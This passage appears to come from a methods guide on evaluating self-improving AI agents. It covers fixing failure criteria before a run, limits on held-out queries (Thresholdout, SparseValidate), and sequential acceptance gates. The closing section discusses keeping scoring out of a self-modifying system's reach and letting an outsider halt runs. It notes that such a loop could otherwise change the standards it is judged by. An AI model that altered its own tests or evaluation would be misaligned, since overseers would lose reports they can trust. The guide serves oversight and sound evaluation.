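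Whether a narrow gain is worth the harm depends on how people will use the system. If they used it only for tasks like Claw-Eval's multimodal ones and those in the original five benchmarks, Xu's later harness would do better overall than the earlier one when multimodal tasks made up more than about 21% of the total. A developer who can recognise the type of task in advance could keep both versions and use the later one only for multimodal tasks.

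## Setting failure criteria before the run

A claim of improvement means little unless some results would count against it, and the evaluator has to specify those results before seeing any. Otherwise, the evaluator can present almost any value of D as good news. A D of −5 points can be reported as evidence that most of the gain carried over to new tasks, zero as evidence that all of it did, and +5 as evidence that the system improved even more on tasks it had never seen.

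After the run, the evaluator can also choose the scale, the checkpoint and the tasks to exclude. On two of HarnessBank's benchmarks, changing the scale is enough to change which gain is larger. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates the danger with a cartoon about jelly beans. If researchers test enough colours for a link with acne, one colour will eventually give a p-value below 0.05. With 20 independent tests and no real link, the chance of at least one such result is 64%.

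Before the run, the evaluator should write down in one document the failure criteria, the scale, the rule for choosing the final version, the number of attempts per task and how crashes will be handled.

### Five criteria

The evaluator first chooses the smallest held-out gain worth claiming (m), the largest acceptable loss in any ability the system should keep (r), and the number of times anyone may consult the held-out set (B). SE is the standard error of the quantity before it, calculated from paired results as in the section on noise.

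| Criterion | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| No held-out gain | held-out gain − 1.96 × SE < m | Keep the old version and claim no improvement |
| Overfitting | D + 1.96 × SE < 0 | Report only the held-out gain, and vary the training tasks or tighten selection before the next run |
| Suspect test | D − 1.96 × SE > 0 | Suspend the generalisation claim until the checks are finished |
| Regression | change in a protected ability − 1.96 × SE < −r | Block the new version |
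| Spent budget | more than B held-out queries | Stop making decisions with this set and draw new held-out tasks |

*Evidence-Gated Research* (2026) uses a similar approach to decide when a research system may adopt a new model. It requires a margin for each test environment and a rule for collecting data to be declared in advance, and it does not count correlated rows of data as separate evidence.

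The overfitting criterion calls for a mild response because D is expected to be slightly negative even when the split is fair. With enough tasks, even a one-point shortfall will meet the criterion. Such a shortfall means that the training gain overstates the improvement, but the held-out gain can still be large enough to justify using the new version.

Under the regression criterion in the table, a new version passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than r. A small test therefore blocks the new version until the evaluator collects more data. Anthropic's capability check passed a new version unless the data showed a drop, so a small test let most drops through.

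A held-out query occurs whenever a held-out result reaches a person or program that can influence the system. A single pass-or-fail answer counts, because it can decide which version is kept. Looking at the final result also counts if the team then starts another round.

### A worked decision

Suppose an agent attempts 1,600 training tasks and 800 held-out tasks before and after a run. The scores and rates of change are the same as in the noise section's example, but each set has four times as many tasks, which halves the standard errors.

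| | Training set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,600 | 800 |
| Score | 40% → 50% | 55% → 70% |
| Gain | 10 points | 15 points |
| Standard error of the gain | 1.25 points | 1.83 points |

D is +5 points with a standard error of 2.2, so z is about 2.3 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 9.3 points. Before the run, the evaluator set m at 3 points, r at 3 points and B at one query.

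The held-out gain has a lower bound of 15 − 1.96 × 1.83 = 11.4 points, well above the 3-point margin, so the evaluator can credit the improvement. D is not negative, so the overfitting criterion does not apply. However, the lower bound of D is above zero, which makes the test suspect.

The agent should also still follow formatting instructions as well as before, which the evaluator measures on 1,000 separate tasks. The new version newly solves 4% of them and newly fails 5%, a change of −1 point with a standard error of 0.95. The lower bound is −2.9 points, just inside the limit. With only 200 tasks and the same percentages, the lower bound would have been −5.2 points and the new version would have failed the criterion. The team consulted the held-out set once, for this comparison, which was within the team's budget.

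The agent scored 15 points higher on held-out tasks, with a 95% interval from about 11 to 19. It is too early to conclude that it learned something that helps more on new tasks than on its training tasks.

### Why a positive D suspends the claim

The evidence for improvement in this example is the held-out gain and its standard error. If the training gain had been 15 points instead of 10, D would have been zero, but the held-out evidence would have been the same. It would be odd to reject an improvement because the agent gained less in training.

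When D is positive, the question is instead what produced the held-out gain, because the cause determines how much of the gain would remain on other tasks. If the held-out tasks respond more to any improvement, the 15-point gain is real but would be smaller on a different mix of tasks. If answers leaked, some or all of the gain may disappear on fresh tasks. The evaluator should therefore suspend any claim about generalisation and report the 15 points as a measured result whose cause is unresolved.

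The evaluator should also decide in advance what each check would have to show. In this example, the higher held-out baseline does not by itself explain D, although by the rule of thumb it would suggest an easier test. If log-odds had risen as much on the held-out tasks as on the training tasks, the held-out score would have reached 64.7%, a gain of 9.7 points instead of 15. A different mix of hard and easy tasks could still explain D, and matching tasks by difficulty would test that.

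The plan for the checks could be:

- If D falls to about zero after matching, report that the held-out set was more responsive and drop the claim of unusual generalisation.
- If the held-out gain falls below the 3-point margin without the tasks that share templates with the training set, limit the claim to familiar templates.
- If the gain on fresh tasks has a lower bound below 3 points, withdraw the improvement claim until a larger test supports it.
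- If the gain holds on fresh tasks and D stays clearly positive after matching, accept the generalisation claim.

The fresh test needs to be larger than the original one. If the true D is 5 points, another 800 tasks would give a z of at least 1.96 only about 62% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,650 fresh tasks. With a smaller test, the evaluator could easily mistake a lack of data for evidence that D was not real.

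### HarnessBank's significance gate

Some self-improving systems already apply fixed rules to each proposed change. In HarnessBank, Luo and colleagues first test a new harness on a random subset of the training tasks. The evaluation has to finish without infrastructure failures, and the new code has to run at least once. The program then compares the new harness with its parent on the same tasks, averaging the difference over three attempts for each task. The new harness passes only if the mean difference is positive and z is at least 1.96. Harnesses that pass are then tested on the full training set.

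The team removed the significance gate on Terminal-Bench 2 to see whether it mattered. The final harness had the same test score as with the gate, 45.4%. But without the gate, the system also stored two harnesses whose gains were indistinguishable from noise, including one whose new code never ran, and used such harnesses as parents for later edits. It also continued to the 20-round limit, while the full system finished after 10 rounds.

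The reason was that accepting any higher score showed apparent progress where there was none. In rounds after the search had converged, when new candidates were no better than their parent, this rule still registered an improvement 62–76% of the time, whether the score came from one attempt per task or the average of three. Averaging makes a lucky lead smaller, but a candidate no better than its parent still scores higher about half the time. If a round has two such candidates, the chance that at least one outscores its parent is about 75%.

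A useless candidate should pass the z ≥ 1.96 rule about 2.5% of the time, but among ten independent useless candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 22%. This ablation covers one benchmark, where the gate reduced computing time but did not improve the final score.

Luo and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own code and had no such gate. On LiveCode, it chose a version that had scored 73.3% on 15 tasks, with one attempt at each. That version scored 53.3% when the team evaluated it again. On Omni-MATH, the final version scored 1.1 points lower on the test set than the unimproved agent.

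### Regimes and a threshold of zero

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a loop that repairs an agent's answers to questions about long chat histories. A language model studies failures on 50 questions and writes a repair, usually a change to the agent's instructions. If the repair helps on those 50 questions, the loop tests it on 100 others and keeps it as long as accuracy on the 100 does not fall.

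Across five runs with different random splits, the model wrote 44 repairs. Only 16 reached the 100-question test, and 14 of those passed. Final scores on the 100 questions rose by 5 to 10 points in four runs and by 1 point in the fifth.

The fifth run shows that a threshold of zero can let the loop accept a change that erases earlier measured gains. Five successive versions of the instructions measured 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points above the original, and the loop accepted them all. Nakajima reports the final 1-point gain instead of the 9-point peak, because picking the best version afterwards would be selection on the outcome.

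Nakajima proposes raising the threshold to 2 points and stopping when gains level off. Many useless repairs would still pass. Suppose a useless repair changes the result on 12 of the 100 questions, a typical number in these runs, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The repair would pass a threshold of zero 61% of the time and a threshold of 2 points 39% of the time. The threshold would have to be 8 points to bring this rate below 5%. A larger question set would allow a lower threshold, which is probably better when real repairs add only a few points.

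The loop also uses the same 100 questions for every decision in a run, so they are a validation set, as the first section uses the term. Nakajima acknowledges this and recommends a final test on a third set that the loop has never used.

An earlier run shows why the written plan should require the program to save the result of every task. The run's score rose by 18 points on the 50 working questions and by 4 on the held-out ones, which gives a D of −14. That looks like overfitting, but the program saved only the totals, so nobody can calculate the standard error of D from paired results.

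### Five measures fixed before anyone read the data

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, went further in fixing their criteria. Their agent, a 27-billion-parameter language model, carries out household tasks in ALFWorld. Between work sessions, it studies its own failures and may rewrite part of its weights. It can test an edit on practice tasks, then ask once for a comparison on 256 reserved tasks. Its instructions are to keep the edit only if the rate of the target failure clearly falls and the share of completed tasks does not clearly fall.

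The agent kept one edit in four nights. On the fourth night, a new edit seemed to raise the completion rate on the practice tasks, but the rate on the reserved tasks did not rise, so the agent withdrew the edit.

The researchers then compared the edited and original agents on separate held-out tasks, with 48 random seeds per task. They had set a significance level for each of five measures before reading any of the data:

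| Measure | Original | Edited | Required p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 41.6% | 45.2% | 0.01 |
| Tasks completed within 40 steps | 36.5% | 40.0% | 0.005 |
| Steps without an action | 45.9% | 39.5% | 0.001 |
| Tokens per episode | 15,100 | 13,900 | 0.001 |
| Steps per episode | 38.5 | 37.2 | 0.005 |

All five passed, each with p below 0.0001. The significance levels also limit the combined chance of a false positive. The original plan capped that chance at 0.09 across all its tests, including tests of edits from later nights, and the four measures added later raise the cap to 0.102.

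Fan and colleagues did not set their criteria before seeing every relevant result. They had already run a smaller test of the same edit, with eight seeds per task, and they used the earlier episodes to choose the 40-step limit. They also added four of the five measures while the final test was running, though before reading its results. The final test is still fair because its seeds were new and its p-values are far below the required levels. But the edit had already looked promising when they planned the test, so it was not a random draw from the edits the agent might have written.

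### Thresholdout

The last criterion, the spent budget, matters because repeated use of a held-out set can produce a false gain that D does not reveal. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with a random label and 10,000 features unrelated to it. A simulated analyst kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest training correlations.

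The classifier scored over 63% on both the training and held-out sets, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. Measured from a 50% baseline, both gains were about 13 points, so D was about zero even though there was no true gain. Only a limit on held-out queries would have caught the problem.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst has full access to the training set. To check a version of a system, the analyst submits it and the algorithm does the following:

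1. It calculates the version's average score on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. It adds random noise to a fixed threshold T, such as 4 points.
3. If the two averages differ by no more than the noisy threshold, it returns the training average.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with a little noise added and subtracts one from a budget B.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

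Suppose a version scores 62% in training and 60% on held-out tasks. With T at 4 points, the algorithm will usually return 62%, and the analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree. If another version scores 70% and 58%, the algorithm will return a score close to 58% and use up one unit of the budget. The noise makes it hard to work out how any single held-out task affected the result, so the analyst cannot gradually fit a system to those tasks.

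Under the guarantee, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within a chosen error τ of the version's true average score. The guarantee holds until the analyst has submitted B versions whose training scores differ from their true averages by more than τ/2. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of held-out examples, n, provided B grows more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a related method, notes the same quadratic limit on "bad" hypotheses.

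The proof requires more held-out examples than is practical for real agents. With an error of 5 points, a 5% chance of failure, 100 queries and a budget of 10, the paper's formula requires about 55 million. Dwork and colleagues do not intend these constants for direct use. Their experiment used much less noise than the proof requires, and 10,000 held-out examples were enough to prevent the false 63% result. In a second experiment, where 20 features carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

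Even in that looser form, Thresholdout is poorly suited to agents. Its answers can be wrong by about the size of the threshold, so a 4-point threshold hides most improvements from harness edits. The guarantee also assumes that held-out tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution, but bugs from the same repository aren't independent.

Another difficulty is that the algorithm compares scores, not gains. If the held-out set starts 10 points easier, nearly every query will exceed the threshold and the budget will soon run out. An evaluator can avoid this by submitting each task's change in score instead of the score itself, rescaled from −1, 0 and +1 to 0, 0.5 and 1. The training and held-out averages then differ by D/2, so with a threshold of 4 points the algorithm reacts when D is beyond about 8 points in either direction.

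A simpler algorithm in the same paper, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no and limits the number of yes answers. Suppose a team may ask up to 20 times whether a new version passes the held-out test, and gets at most two passes. The earlier answers can then multiply the chance of a false pass on the twentieth question by up to 211, according to the paper's bound. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a z-score of about 3.5 instead of 1.96. This rule is demanding, but a team could apply it to a few hundred tasks.

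### Checking after every task

An evaluator may want to stop a comparison early when the answer is clear. Checking an ordinary z-test after every task makes a false positive more likely, because each check is another chance for a lucky result. *PACE* (2026) describes a gate for self-improving agents that allows continuous checking. The gate starts with E = 1 and ignores tasks on which the old and new versions get the same result. It multiplies E by 1 + λ when only the new version is right, and by 1 − λ when only the old version is right. It accepts the new version if E reaches 1/α.

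With λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05, E must reach 20, which takes at least eight net wins (1.5⁸ = 25.6). If the new version is no better than the old one, E does not tend to rise, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the evaluator checks it.

That 5% applies to each proposed edit. Over 20 useless edits, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 64% if the decisions are independent. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) addresses this by setting one error budget for the whole run and giving each successive edit a smaller share. Once the budget is used up, the system accepts no further changes. The paper does not prove that the complete system is safe, partly because an accepted edit can change the tasks the agent later faces.

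*PACE* reports that a variant with stricter control of false discoveries was so conservative that it sometimes missed the genuine improvement.

### False alarms and missed failures

Five criteria can produce many false alarms if the evaluator does not calculate their rates in advance. If the new version in the worked decision has no effect on any protected ability, the regression criterion would still block it about 12% of the time with 1,000 tasks. With five independent abilities, at least one test would block it about 46% of the time. Doubling each test to 2,000 tasks reduces this to about 3%.

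Small tests also miss real effects. HarnessBank's SWE-bench gain of 5.1 points had a z of 0.78 on 26 tasks, which implies a standard error of about 6.5 points. The gain would have needed to be at least about 13 points to pass. If the true gain was 5.1 points, a test of this size would detect it about 12% of the time.

If the test misses a regression, a worse system passes. In Fan and colleagues' comparison on reserved tasks, the change in completion rate had a standard error of 2.1 points. If an edit truly lowered the completion rate by 3 points, the agent would detect a clear fall, meaning one of more than two standard errors, only about 28% of the time. The kept edit raised completion by 3.9 points in that comparison, so there is no sign that it caused a regression, but the rule offers little protection against moderate harm.

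How strict each criterion should be depends on the consequences of acting on a false alarm. A false alarm about a positive D leads to some extra checks, so an evaluator might lower the threshold to 1.64 and accept more false alarms. Blocking a useful version does more harm, but it may still be less harmful than missing a dangerous regression. Evaluators have to make these choices before the run too, because a team that has just seen a 15-point gain will find reasons to relax the criteria.

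### Who holds the tests and can stop the run

A self-improving system should not be able to change its own evaluation. HarnessBank keeps scoring and statistical tests in a part of the program that the system cannot edit. Nakajima likewise does not let the loop alter the categories it uses to diagnose failures, since the loop could then change the standards it is judged by.

Fan and colleagues gave their agent more authority. Outside code ran the tests and refused requests for reserved tasks, but the agent decided whether to keep or withdraw an edit. It followed its instructions on the fourth night, but one such case is weak evidence that a different agent would. The decision rule is also simple enough for a program to enforce.

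A sensible arrangement is to give the held-out tasks to someone outside the team that builds the system. This person runs the tests, counts the queries and returns only the answers the written plan allows. They should also be able to stop the run without the builders' agreement when a protected ability regresses or the query budget runs out. In a small team, a colleague from another project could take this role. If the builders want to override a criterion, they should write down the reason and publish it with the result.
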